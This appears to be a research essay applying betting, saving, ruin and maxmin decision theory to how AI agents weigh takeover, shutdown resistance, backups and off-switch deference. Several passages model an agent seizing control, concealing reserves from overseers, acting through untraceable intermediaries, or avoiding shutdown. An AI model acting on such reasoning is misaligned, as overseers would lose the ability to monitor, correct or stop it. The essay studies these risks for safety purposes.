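In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), the economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor is virtually certain to end up richer if the series is long enough, but argued that this doesn't make the rule best for people with other attitudes to risk, however many bets they face.

In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson compared three investors whose utility functions are the square root of wealth, the logarithm of wealth, and −1 divided by wealth. On the 60% bet, they would stake about 38%, 20% and 10% of their wealth, respectively. Each would stake the same fraction whether facing one bet or a thousand. After 100 bets, the square-root investor's median result is only 1.1 times the starting fortune, far below the log investor's 7.5. Copying the log investor would still be a mistake by the square-root investor's own standards,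 because the square-root investor cares more about the rare futures in which large stakes pay off enormously. As Samuelson wrote in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, reprinted in 2011, the log investor will very probably "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

Ziemba, who has used Kelly betting professionally, concedes most of this. He and a colleague simulated a gambler who starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets by the Kelly rule, each with an average profit of 14%. In 166 of 1,000 runs, the gambler finished with more than 100 times the starting money, but in 130 he failed to finish ahead, and in the worst he ended with $18. Ziemba's reply to Samuelson draws on the economist Harry Markowitz, who showed that the rule is optimal in the long run if utility depends on the growth rate achieved instead of on final wealth. That preference is coherent but differs from Samuelson's,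 so the reply doesn't refute him. Kelly had already said that if a gambler stops after a fixed number of bets, how he should bet depends on how he values being broke against having a fortune.

Kelly betting can also take a very long time to pull ahead. After 100 bets with a 60% chance of winning each, the Kelly bettor has only about a 70% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes half as much. That chance reaches 95% after roughly a thousand bets. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reaches a similar conclusion for risky business ventures and undiversified speculation.

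Log utility doesn't appear to be an instrumental goal that most agents would converge on. Demski (2021), in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, had expected to find an argument that agents with many different goals would bet by the Kelly rule as a means to those goals, but gave up because of a result by the economist Jan Mossin. Mossin showed that some other utility functions, such as the square root, also let an agent treat each bet as if it were the last. The square-root investor's stake therefore doesn't move towards 20% as the number of remaining bets grows.

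Samuelson's objection matters a great deal for deciding how to bet, but less for predicting which AI systems would end up powerful. An AI with log utility could come to own most of the resources even if it has no better reason for its preferences than any other AI.

### Could the careful agent be more dangerous?

One online forum contributor argues that an AI with log utility would be more dangerous than a risk-neutral one. The risk-neutral AI wants to win quickly, because an earlier victory gives it more galaxies to use, so it accepts plans that are much more likely to fail. It also keeps betting double-or-nothing until it loses everything, so it destroys itself in most futures. The log AI plans carefully and wins in nearly all of them. On this view, a risk-seeking AI would be safer still, since it might ask to be let out of confinement instead of spending time on deception. The log AI would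 also look the most capable and useful, which would presumably make developers more willing to deploy it.

Suppose an AI needs 64 times its present resources to take control, and can gain them only through even-money bets that it wins 60% of the time. An AI that stakes everything on each bet needs six wins in a row, which has a 4.7% chance of happening. A Kelly bettor is almost certain to reach that level eventually, but takes a little over 200 bets on average. If people could stop either AI after six bets, the Kelly bettor would at most have tripled its resources, and only the AI that stakes everything could have taken control. The argument therefore depends on a long, uninterrupted series of bets.

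The argument also assumes that the gambler can't spread its risks. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a 2023 forum post, contrasts two casino games that each offer a 60% chance of doubling the stake. Bob has to put his whole stake on one ticket, while Alice can buy a hundred one-dollar tickets that win or lose independently. If Alice spends her $100, she will probably end up with about $120, and she has practically no chance of losing everything. An agent with log utility in her position would also spend nearly all its money. A risk-neutral AI with many independent projects would be in a similar position and might survive for a long time. A takeover plan is probably more like Bob's ticket, because overseers who discover one part of the plan may well shut down the rest.

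Betting by the Kelly rule reaches a distant target in the shortest average time, so an AI that wanted above all to minimize that time would bet carefully. The risk-neutral AI gambles because it wants the highest average amount of resources, and a tiny chance of an enormous amount can dominate that average.

### Takeover as one indivisible bet

The Kelly rule lets a gambler stake a small part of a fortune. An agent attempting a takeover may have to risk everything at once. Let w be the wealth it keeps if it doesn't try, W the wealth it gets if it succeeds, and f the floor, meaning what it is left with if it fails. An agent with log utility makes the attempt if

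p ln W + (1 − p) ln f > ln w

which means that its chance of success p must satisfy

p > ln(w/f) / ln(W/f)

With w = 100 and f = 1, agents with different utility functions would need these chances of success:

| Prize W | Risk-neutral agent | Log agent | CARA agent, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 67% | 63% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 33% | 63% |
| 10^20 | Practically zero | 10% | 63% |

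For a prize of 1,000, the log agent is slightly more cautious than the CARA agent. For an extremely large prize, it is far bolder because its utility has no upper limit. Paying the log agent to stay peaceful is also expensive. When the prize is 10^20, raising its threshold from 10% to 50% requires increasing its safe wealth from 100 to 10 billion.

The floor, which is what the agent has left if it fails, matters as much as the prize. If the floor is 10^−20 units instead of 1, the chance of success the agent requires before it gambles for the largest prize rises from 10% to 55%. If the floor is zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, and the agent refuses any option that risks ruin as long as it has one that doesn't.

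The same assumption gives the agent a very strong incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent has 100 units and faces a 10% chance of a shutdown that would leave it with f. It would give up as many as 37 units to remove that risk if f is 1, and more than 99 if f is 10^−20. If f is zero, it would give up any amount short of all 100. If every option carries some chance of leaving it with zero, they all score minus infinity and the agent can't rank them. If f is just above zero, it would usually choose the option with the lowest chance of shutdown, which could be a takeover.

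So a low floor protects people from a reckless takeover attempt but makes the agent harder to switch off. Compensating the agent for shutdown would raise the floor, but it would also give the agent less to lose from a failed takeover, unless it forfeited the compensation by attempting one.

This kind of caution also disappears if the agent can stake part of its resources instead of all of them. Suppose a scheme has a 50% chance of returning ten times the stake, and the agent loses only the stake if it fails. An agent with log utility and 100 units would refuse to stake everything, because failure would leave it with nothing, but under the Kelly rule it would stake 44. Such an agent always stakes something on a favourable bet if it can make the stake small enough. An AI that could limit its losses by acting through an untraceable intermediary might therefore try things it would never attempt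 in its own name.

### Waiting for good odds

In the example with a prize of 1,000, log utility can't make an AI more dangerous if it gets only one opportunity for takeover. The log agent attempts a takeover when its chance of success is above 67%, and the risk-neutral agent would attempt it in all those cases and in many others.

Repeated opportunities change this. Suppose each opportunity has a chance of success drawn evenly from between 0 and 100%, which the agent learns before deciding. Each agent keeps to its own threshold, a failed attempt is final, and waiting is safe. The probability that it will have taken over is then:

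| Opportunities | Risk-neutral agent | Log agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28% |
| 2 | 54% | 46% |
| 3 | 55% | 59% |
| 10 | 55% | 82% |

The risk-neutral agent usually attempts the first opportunity it gets and often fails. The log agent waits for better odds, and by the third opportunity it is the more dangerous agent. This is a simple example of the forum argument, and it works here only because neither agent plans ahead. A risk-neutral agent that expected better opportunities would also wait for them, as it did in the earlier version of the three-option case, where it waited to learn whether Seize would succeed. It would then fail less often, and much of the difference between the two agents would disappear.

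The result also depends on the size of the prize. With a prize of 10^20, the log agent's threshold falls to 10%, so it behaves almost exactly like the risk-neutral agent in the table. People concerned mainly with an AI that could gain the whole universe therefore can't assume that log utility would make it patient.

### Rivals and failures that harm other people

The forum argument compares one careful AI with one gambler. With many gamblers, at least one is likely to get lucky. If 1,000 AI systems each stake everything on each of ten independent bets with a 60% chance of winning, about six of them will still be running, each with 1,024 times its starting resources. A Kelly bettor can't have more than about six times its starting resources by then. If the first system to reach 1,000 times its original size could stop all the others, a gambler would probably win. After another ten bets, there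 would be only about a 4% chance that any gambler was left.

Competition also changes how a single agent should bet. In a short contest, another strategy can beat the Kelly rule more than half the time. On one bet with a 60% chance of winning, a rival that stakes 21% of its money finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor whenever the bet wins. SimonM's *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* says an advantage of the rule is that any other strategy can beat it at most half the time, but the theorem behind that claim, by Robert Bell and Thomas Cover, assumes that each player can first exchange its starting money for a fair random amount. An AI that cares only about finishing first may therefore have a reason to take more risk than the Kelly rule allows, especially if it is already behind.

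A gambler's failures may also harm others. For example, a risk-neutral AI might find it worthwhile to build a device with a 20% chance of making faster-than-light travel possible and an 80% chance of destroying everything. Less exotic failures, such as a cyberattack that gets out of control, could also do lasting damage.

Let p be the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds and h the chance that a failed one is also a catastrophe for people. The chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe is then p + (1 − p)h. For a gambler that tries with a 10% chance of success, this is 10% if failures are harmless and 55% if half of them are catastrophic. For a log agent that tries with a 70% chance of success, it is 70% if failures are harmless and 85% if half are catastrophic. The log agent's attempt is more dangerous in both cases, but the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30, and the gambler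 makes attempts that the log agent would turn down. If most failures are catastrophic, how often an AI attempts a takeover matters more than how carefully it plans.

### The three-option case under log utility

With log utility, the three options are worth

Comply: 0.9 × ln 100 + 0.1 × ln 1 = 4.14

Insure: 0.99 × ln 95 + 0.01 × ln 1 = 4.51

Seize: 0.5 × ln 1,000 + 0.5 × ln 1 = 3.45

The log agent chooses Insure, as the CARA agent did, and again ranks Seize last. But it would give up as many as 34 units for the backup, compared with about 14 for the CARA agent and 9 for the risk-neutral agent, because falling from 100 units to 1 is a very large loss for it.

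The log agent would also choose Seize at the same 50% chance of success if a successful takeover brought more than about 8,240 units instead of 1,000. No prize would be large enough to make the CARA agent choose Seize at those odds.

Compensation for shutdown works better on the log agent than on the CARA agent. If making a backup forfeits the money, as before, the log agent complies once a shutdown would leave it with a little over 38 units, whereas the CARA agent needed about 49. Log utility is steep when resources are low, so the log agent gains a lot from the first few units of compensation and is strongly averse to being left with only one.

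### Which agents markets favour

An agent can end up with most of the resources without wanting them very much. Biologists use Kelly's mathematics of betting to study how organisms reproduce in uncertain environments. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* describes the standard model, in which a lineage divides its "bets" among several possible environments, as a gambler might divide money among horses. Lineages that divide their bets well grow faster over many generations, whatever the individual organisms are trying to do.

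Economists have asked whether markets select investors in a similar way. Kelly's paper already contains the basic mechanism. If a gambler can bet on every possible outcome and the bookmaker takes no cut, his fortune grows fastest when he divides all of it among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever odds the bookmaker offers. In a market where investors bet against each other, those who divide their wealth this way gradually take money from everyone else.

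In 1992, Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that when investors save the same share of their wealth, markets of this kind favour those who maximize expected log wealth with correct beliefs. Investors with correct beliefs but a different attitude to risk can end up with less than investors whose beliefs are somewhat wrong. In the 60% bet, for example, a log bettor who wrongly thinks the chance of winning is 57% stakes 14% of their wealth each time and has a median result of 6.2 times the starting fortune after 100 bets. The square-root investor knows the true chance but stakes 38%, and has a median result of 1.1 times the starting fortune.

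Alvaro Sandroni found in 2000 that this result depends on fixing how much investors save, so it isn't a general reason to expect the richest AI systems to behave as if they had log utility. When investors can choose how much to save and can trade claims on every possible outcome, equally patient investors survive if their predictions are accurate, whatever their attitude to risk. Those with less accurate predictions lose their share of the wealth to them. A more patient investor, who saves more, can also outgrow one who bets better.

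In 2008, Scott Condie found that ambiguity-averse investors who follow the maxmin rule can insure themselves fully and survive if total wealth in the economy is the same whatever happens. If total wealth is uncertain, they generally lose out to expected-utility maximizers with correct beliefs, because they act as if the worst distribution in their credal set were the true one.

Ani Guerdjikova and Emanuela Sciubba reached a less pessimistic conclusion in 2015, using a smoother model in which investors don't consider only the worst distribution. Investors who dislike ambiguity less as they get richer may save more as a precaution, which can be enough for them to survive even though they bet as if their beliefs were wrong. An AI that built up reserves because it distrusted its own probabilities might keep a large share of resources for the same reason.

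All these models assume that investors respect each other's property and that nobody can switch a competitor off. An AI system's resources will depend at first on developers and customers, who decide which systems to copy, fund and give access to. They would probably drop a system that kept losing everything and keep one that grew steadily and rarely failed. These choices would favour careful agents even if their utility functions weren't logarithmic, and some of those agents might want resources only to do their work. A developer who tested only for a desire to accumulate resources could miss the systems that were accumulating the most.

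## Building reserves against ruin

The careful agents in the betting models grew rich by betting well. An agent can also accumulate resources deliberately, to guard against unknown losses. Whether it ever has enough depends on its decision rule and on the danger it is preparing for.

### Saving because the future is uncertain

Suppose an agent receives 100 units this year and 100 next year, earns no interest and doesn't mind when it spends. If both incomes are certain, it saves nothing. Now suppose next year's income will be either 50 or 150, with equal probability. Write u′ for marginal utility, the utility that one more unit of spending adds. The agent saves the amount s at which a unit is worth as much this year as it is on average next year:

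u′(100 − s) = ½u′(50 + s) + ½u′(150 + s)

Risk aversion alone doesn't make s positive. In *Saving and Uncertainty*, Leland (1968) showed that a shortfall must also raise marginal utility by more than an equal windfall lowers it. Economists call the resulting saving precautionary, and in 1990 Miles Kimball named the trait behind it prudence. An agent with quadratic utility is risk-averse but not prudent, because its marginal utility falls in a straight line. CARA and log agents are prudent, but they respond differently to wealth. If average income is the same in both years and next year's can still vary by 50 either way, they save these amounts:

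| Average income | Quadratic utility | CARA, α = 0.01 | Log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

A simple formula explains the CARA column. If income has a normal distribution with variance σ², a CARA agent values it at its average minus a risk premium of ασ²/2. With a standard deviation of 50 and α = 0.01, the premium is 12.5 units. The agent saves half of that, 6.25, so that this year's spending equals the guaranteed amount it would accept in place of next year's uncertain spending. The table has 6.0 because income there takes only two values. Wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so a CARA agent saves the same amount against a given risk whether it is rich or poor, while a rich log agent saves very little.

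### Fear against impatience

Most people don't save forever, because they also want to spend. In the economist Christopher Carroll's model (1992), households would borrow against their future income if it were certain, but uncertainty makes them reluctant to run their savings down too far. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, define a household's target wealth as the level at which the precautionary motive exactly offsets impatience. A household with less than this saves, because its precautionary motive is stronger than its impatience, and one with more spends.

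A target exists only if the agent is impatient enough relative to the growth of its income. Consider an agent with log utility that earns 3% interest and values next year's utility at 96% of this year's. Without risk, its spending would shrink by about 1.1% a year, so it has a target if its average income is steady. If it values next year's utility at 98%, its spending would instead grow by about 0.9% a year without risk, so it has no target on the same income but does have one if its income grows by 2% a year.

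The target is a ratio of wealth to income, so an agent whose long-run income rises tenfold wants a reserve ten times as large. Carroll and Shanker also show that a whole population can have a stable ratio even when individuals don't. A person's ratio can rise sharply because their income has collapsed, but that person then counts for little in the total.

Under CARA, fear doesn't fade as wealth grows, so it can outweigh impatience at every level of wealth. Even if fear does fade, a prudent agent may never stop building reserves if it is patient. *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty* (Chamberlain and Wilson, 2000) studies consumers whose utility from each period's spending has a ceiling. If the long-run interest rate is at least as high as the rate at which they discount the future, and their income is unpredictable enough, their spending eventually grows without limit, and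 so must their wealth.

The argument tracks the marginal value of wealth over time. When the interest rate is at least as high as the agent's discount rate, the agent saves until this value is at least as high today as its expected value tomorrow, adjusted for interest and discounting. A quantity that never rises on average and can't go below zero must eventually settle at some level. This level can't be positive while income remains unpredictable, so the marginal value falls to zero, which requires ever more wealth. If income is certain and the two rates are equal, spending levels off instead.

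CARA utility has such a ceiling, which makes an agent easy to dissuade from a gamble but doesn't make a patient agent stop saving. Chamberlain and Wilson also report an earlier result by Jack Schechtman for consumers who can't borrow, earn no interest and don't discount the future. Their spending settles at their average income while their savings grow without limit, so they never use most of what they save.

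### Smaller losses or less likely ones

Savings soften a loss but don't prevent it. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, applied the distinction to countries seeking security. A country might, for instance, stockpile food to reduce the harm from a blockade or maintain a navy to deter one.

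Resisting shutdown is self-protection. The Insure option in the three-option case is also self-protection, despite its name, because the backup makes shutdown less likely but doesn't reduce the loss if it happens. Compensation for shutdown would be insurance, and it would leave the off switch working.

A more risk-averse agent pays at least as much for self-insurance as a less risk-averse one, because self-insurance moves resources from good outcomes to bad ones. Self-protection is less predictable. Suppose an agent has 100 units, shutdown would leave it with 10, and any payment for protection comes out of what it has in either case. It would pay at most these amounts:

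| Change in the chance of shutdown | Risk-neutral | CARA, α = 0.01 | Log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 0 | 9.0 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| From 90% to 80% | 9.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The cautious agents pay more than the risk-neutral one to resist shutdown when it is unlikely, as they did for the backup, but less when it is nearly certain, because the money will probably come out of their last 10 units. So risk aversion can weaken resistance to an almost inevitable shutdown, provided that the agent keeps something it values after shutdown and that resisting uses some of it up. In the three-option case, shutdown leaves the agent with 1 unit whether or not it has paid for a backup, so buying one doesn't reduce what it keeps.

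### How large a reserve is enough

Insurers face a similar problem, and their mathematics gives a reserve a definite size. An insurer starts with a reserve u, receives a steady income c and pays claims of random size X, with an average of λ claims a year. Ruin happens when the reserve falls below zero. *Approximations to ultimate ruin probabilities with a Wienner process perturbation* (2021) includes the standard result, the Cramér–Lundberg bound:

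probability of ruin ≤ e^(−Ru)

In the simplest version of the model, R is the positive solution of

λ(M(R) − 1) = cR

where M(R) is the average of e^(RX). At this value of R, the quantity e^(−R × reserve) stays the same on average over time. It starts at e^(−Ru) and is at least 1 at the moment of ruin, so the chance of ruin can't be more than e^(−Ru). The same exponential appears in CARA utility, and R is the degree of risk aversion at which a CARA agent would be indifferent between taking on a year of this business and staying out of it.

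Suppose an agent suffers one loss a year on average, losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 units, and its income is about 11.1 units a year. R is then about 0.01. The agent needs a reserve of about 461 units to bring the bound on its probability of ruin down to 1%, about 921 units for 0.01%, and about 2,763 for one in a trillion. Each extra 230 units divides the bound by about ten, so even extreme safety takes a fairly modest reserve.

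An agent that accepts a 1% risk of ruin can stop accumulating once it has 461 units, but one that ranks a lower probability of ruin above everything else can never stop, because each extra unit lowers the probability a little. According to *A Note on Realistic Dividends in Actuarial Surplus Models* (2016), the mathematician Bruno de Finetti noted in 1957 that companies following such a criterion would let their surplus grow to infinity. Bostrom's superintelligence behaves the same way, building ever stronger defences for tiny gains in safety.

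Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, compared a survival maximizer with an agent that also gets utility from its actions. The survival maximizer takes the same action however rich it is. If it doesn't discount the future, it picks the action with the highest ratio of average gain to variance, m/v, and its chance of ruin from wealth y is e^(−2(m/v)y). Given a choice between an average gain of 5 with variance 1,000 and an average gain of 10 with variance 4,000, it chooses the first, which has slower growth. Starting with 461 units, it then has a 1% chance of ruin instead of 10%. Under some further assumptions, the utility maximizer accepts more risk and slower growth as it gets richer, in return for more utility now.

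De Finetti proposed that companies should instead maximize the expected present value of the dividends they pay before ruin. *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008) recounts his proof that when the surplus moves up or down by one unit at a time, the best rule is a barrier, where the company keeps a fixed reserve and pays out everything above it. Miao (2026) proves in *When are dividend barriers optimal?* that barriers aren't always best, because for many types of claim a company can do best by paying out all of a small surplus but keeping part of a larger one. A small reserve presumably adds too little safety to be worth holding, much as the log agent in the earlier table gives up little to resist a shutdown that will probably happen anyway.

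The actuary Hans Gerber objected that de Finetti's criterion leads to policies that make eventual ruin certain. If a company never holds more than a fixed reserve, a long enough run of bad luck will exhaust it. The agent that stops at 461 units will also eventually fail if it spends everything above that amount. Its 1% bound covers the whole future only if it keeps its later profits, so that its reserve tends to keep growing. A fixed tolerance for risk therefore limits the reserve only when it applies to a fixed period. Regulators set such tolerances for insurers. *M8 Ruin Models* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a 99% chance of staying solvent over a period.

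The size of the reserve also depends on the kind of loss. The bound requires light-tailed losses, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare. If the chance of ruin instead fell as 10/u, an agent would need 1,000 units for a 1% risk and 100,000 for a 0.01% risk. An agent may also need a larger reserve if it doesn't know R. If a maxmin agent thinks R could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.01, it plans for 0.005 and needs 921 units for the 1% bound. If it can't rule out values arbitrarily close to zero, no finite reserve is enough.

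### When reserves provoke a response

The insurer's claims don't depend on how rich it is. People who oversee an AI system, however, may become more likely to stop it as its reserves grow. Suppose ordinary bad luck ruins an agent with probability e^(−0.01u), and each unit it holds adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance that people shut it down. The two risks add up to at most

e^(−0.01u) + 0.0001u

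This total is lowest when one more unit reduces the first risk by exactly as much as it increases the second, which happens when e^(−0.01u) = 0.01. The best reserve is therefore about 461 units, with a total risk of about 5.6%. With 921 units, bad luck would almost never ruin the agent, but the total risk would be 9.2%. So even an agent that cares only about avoiding ruin would stop at about 461 units.

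| Added chance of shutdown per 100 units | Best reserve | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 691 | 0.8% |
| 1 percentage point | 461 | 5.6% |
| 10 percentage points | 230 | 33% |

Making the response ten times as strong reduces the best reserve by just 230 units. The agent prefers to hold nothing only once the response is 100 times as strong as in the example, at a full percentage point per unit.

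The limit also assumes that people can see the reserve and remain able to stop the agent. An agent that can hide its wealth will treat hidden units as free of the added risk. If nobody could stop an agent with 2,000 units, its total risk would be close to zero. It would try to reach that size if it thought the chance of being caught on the way was below about 5.6%. In the example, growing openly to 2,000 units would carry a 20% chance of shutdown, so the agent stays at 461.

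Others may respond by building up their own reserves instead. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem between states in 1978 as the security dilemma. Measures that make one state safer make others less safe, so the others arm too, even if nobody wants a war. Suppose two agents each want 200 units plus half of whatever the other holds. They settle at 400 units each. If each wants 200 plus 90% of the other's holding, they settle at 2,000 each. If each wants 200 more than the other, neither ever stops accumulating.

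Jervis argued that the security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when others can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Money and computing power serve either purpose. Even if an agent hides a backup purely for defense, its overseers have reason to tighten their controls, which may then make a second backup seem more necessary to the agent.

A response to the agent's growing reserves can restrain it or set off a race, depending on whether more reserves would help the agent counter that response. In the worked example, extra reserves raise the risk of shutdown and can't be used to reduce it, so the agent stops building them. If the agent could use reserves to evade the new controls, stronger controls might give it a reason to build more.

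The decision rule can also limit reserves, if the agent values another use of the next unit of resources more than the safety it would add. Carroll's households limit their savings because they are impatient to spend, and de Finetti's companies limit their reserves because they want to pay dividends. Neither risk aversion nor a ceiling on utility provides such a limit by itself. A developer could try to copy the dividend rule by training an agent to hand over everything above a fixed reserve, but the agent would have to value handing over the surplus more than the extra safety. It would also have to accept that it will eventually fail, which is unlikely if it treats shutdown as the worst possible outcome.

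## Worst-case rules when shutdown or modification counts as ruin

An agent that saves against ruin has to estimate how likely ruin is. If the danger is that people will switch it off, it may be able to give only a range of probabilities. If it follows the maxmin rule, it then plans for the worst distribution in that range. Whether it resists shutdown depends on how wide the range is and, even more, on how low it scores shutdown.

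### The maxmin rule in the three-option case

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal article 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on an agent's preferences. Most of the conditions are standard, but two deal with ambiguity. Under certainty-independence, mixing two gambles with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, never reverses the agent's preference between them. Expected-utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third gamble, which rules out a preference for hedging. Under uncertainty aversion, an agent that is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. An agent satisfies all the conditions exactly when it follows the maxmin rule for some utility function and some credal set. Adding the same number to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive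 number, does not change the agent's choices.

Suppose the agent in the three-option case values each unit equally but knows the probabilities only within these ranges:

| Option | What the agent knows | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2–30% chance of shutdown | 70.3 | 98.0 |
| Insure | 0.5–3% chance of shutdown | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| Seize | 5–60% chance of success | 50.95 | 600.4 |

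The maxmin agent chooses Insure. If Seize were unavailable, it would give up almost 28 units for the backup, about three times as much as the risk-neutral agent that knew the probabilities. Ambiguity has the same effect here as risk aversion did earlier, even though this agent is risk-neutral about units.

The agent also needs more compensation for shutdown. If making a backup or attempting a takeover forfeits the money, the agent complies once shutdown after compliance is worth about 74 units to it, compared with about 41 for the risk-neutral agent. If the money is paid regardless, raising the value of shutdown above about 46 units makes Seize the best option, because a failed takeover is no longer so bad. Overseers could instead make themselves more predictable. The agent would comply without compensation if they could convince it that its chance of shutdown under Comply was below 7.9%.

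The rule gives only weak protection against Seize. The agent would choose Seize if it could be sure the chance of success was at least about 9%, or if the prize were 2,000 units instead of 1,000. A utility function with a ceiling, such as CARA, removes this weakness for large prizes, but the agent still chooses Insure.

On the same ranges, an agent that uses minimax regret instead chooses Seize, which can fall short of the best option by at most 47 units, compared with 508 for Insure and 530 for Comply. Minimizing regret can therefore be far more dangerous to other people than protecting the agent from bad outcomes.

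### The off-switch game

So far shutdown has been a pure loss to the agent, but the people who switch it off may know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this possibility. A robot is considering an action that would bring a person utility U. The robot aims only to maximize the person's utility, but it is unsure what U is. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch, for a payoff of U; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

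If the person always chooses correctly, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. Its expected payoff is the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as high as both the average of U and 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, who helped design the model. A robot assistant thinks an expensive hotel would be worth anywhere from −40 to 60 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because the user approves 60% of the time, gaining 30 on average, and otherwise loses nothing. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the robot still asks, but the advantage is only 0.5.

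Neth points out that the robot might mishear the answer. In the second case, a 1.3% chance of confusing yes with no is enough to make it book without asking. In the first case, the chance would have to be above about 31%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make mistakes, especially when little is at stake. A robot that is certain of U waits only if the person never errs. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. If the person's decision is unrelated to U, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that when people are imperfectly rational, only an uncertain robot will leave its off switch enabled. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) finds that when the person and the AI have different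 information, allowing limited communication between them can make the AI defer less.

### A worst-case version

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for policies that are robust to a class of human behaviour. In the following invented version of their game, the agent uses the maxmin rule. The action is either good, with utility G, or a mistake, with utility −L. Shutdown has utility −D, where D ≥ 0. The person tries to approve good actions and stop mistakes, but errs with probability q < 1/2.

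Suppose the agent can't rule out that its action is certain to be a mistake. Acting then guarantees only −L. Deferring guarantees

−(1 − q)D − qL

because the person stops the mistake with probability 1 − q and lets it through with probability q. As q is below 1/2, deferring always turns out better than this if the action is good. The agent therefore prefers deferring to acting exactly when D is less than L. The person's error rate makes no difference, because when disaster is otherwise certain, any chance that someone will prevent it is an improvement.

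If the agent switches itself off, it is certain to lose D. If D is less than L, the most it could lose by acting, switching off is better than deferring to anyone who might err, since deferring leaves some chance of losing L. If D is greater than L, acting is better than both. An agent this pessimistic therefore never strictly prefers to defer to a fallible person, and will either switch itself off or act without consulting its overseers.

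Deferring makes sense if the agent can rule out certain disaster. Let h be the highest probability of a mistake that it considers possible. It prefers deferring to acting if

h(1 − q)(L − D) > (1 − h)q(G + D)

and prefers deferring to switching itself off if

(1 − h)(1 − q)(G + D) > hq(L − D)

With G = 10, L = 100 and q = 10%, the agent behaves as follows:

| Utility of shutdown (−D) | Acts without asking | Defers | Switches itself off |
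|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | h below 1% | 1–47% | Above 47% |
| −20 | Below 4% | 4–77% | Above 77% |
| −50 | Below 12% | 12–92% | Above 92% |
| −90 | Below 53% | 53–99% | Above 99% |
| Below −100 | Always | Never | Never |

If the agent is also unsure how reliable people are, it plans for the highest error rate it can't rule out. With D = 20 and an error rate that could be as high as 30%, it defers only when h is between about 14% and 47%. The agent is more willing to defer when it is pessimistic about its own action, but less willing when it is pessimistic about people.

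In the original game, the robot has the person's utility function, so shutdown is only as bad for the robot as it is for the person. A person who shared the scores in the last row would never press the switch, because they would prefer even the worst mistake to shutdown. An agent can have such scores only if it cares about continuing to run for reasons the person doesn't share.

### Death, ignorance and shifted rewards

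An agent can develop such a stake in its survival without anyone intending it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1.

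Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, since an agent that receives no further observations can take no further actions. They prove that the agent behaves as if death were a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, although its goal doesn't specify that reward. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are positive and seeks death if they are all negative.

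Adding a constant c to every reward normally makes no difference to a reinforcement learner that runs forever. Here, the agent receives c only while it is alive, so c acts as a bonus for each step it survives.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example that makes the effect easy to calculate. A safe action always brings a reward of 1. A risky action brings 2, but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The agent multiplies the reward at step t by 2^(−t). Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If we add c to every reward, these values become 1 + c and (2 + c)/3, so the agent switches to the risky action when c is below −1/2. With rewards of 0.2 and 1.2, for instance, it chooses the risky action even though both rewards are positive.

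Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to, before it became superintelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

The agent's behaviour changes because the shift applies to every reward except the one for death. If the reward for death shifted too, the agent's choices would stay the same. This is also true under the maxmin rule, since Gilboa and Schmeidler's utilities have no fixed zero.

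Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability has to mean death. It may mean only that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, leaving it ignorant of what comes next. They represent this ignorance by a credal set in which the missing probability can fall on any continuation, and value each plan by its worst case over that set, as the maxmin rule does. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, this gives the same values as the death interpretation, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. In their example the lowest reward is 1, so the interpretations disagree:

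| Interpretation of the missing probability | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with a reward of 0 from then on | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ignorance, valued at the worst continuation | 1 | 1.33 |
| No meaning, so the agent rescales the rest to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

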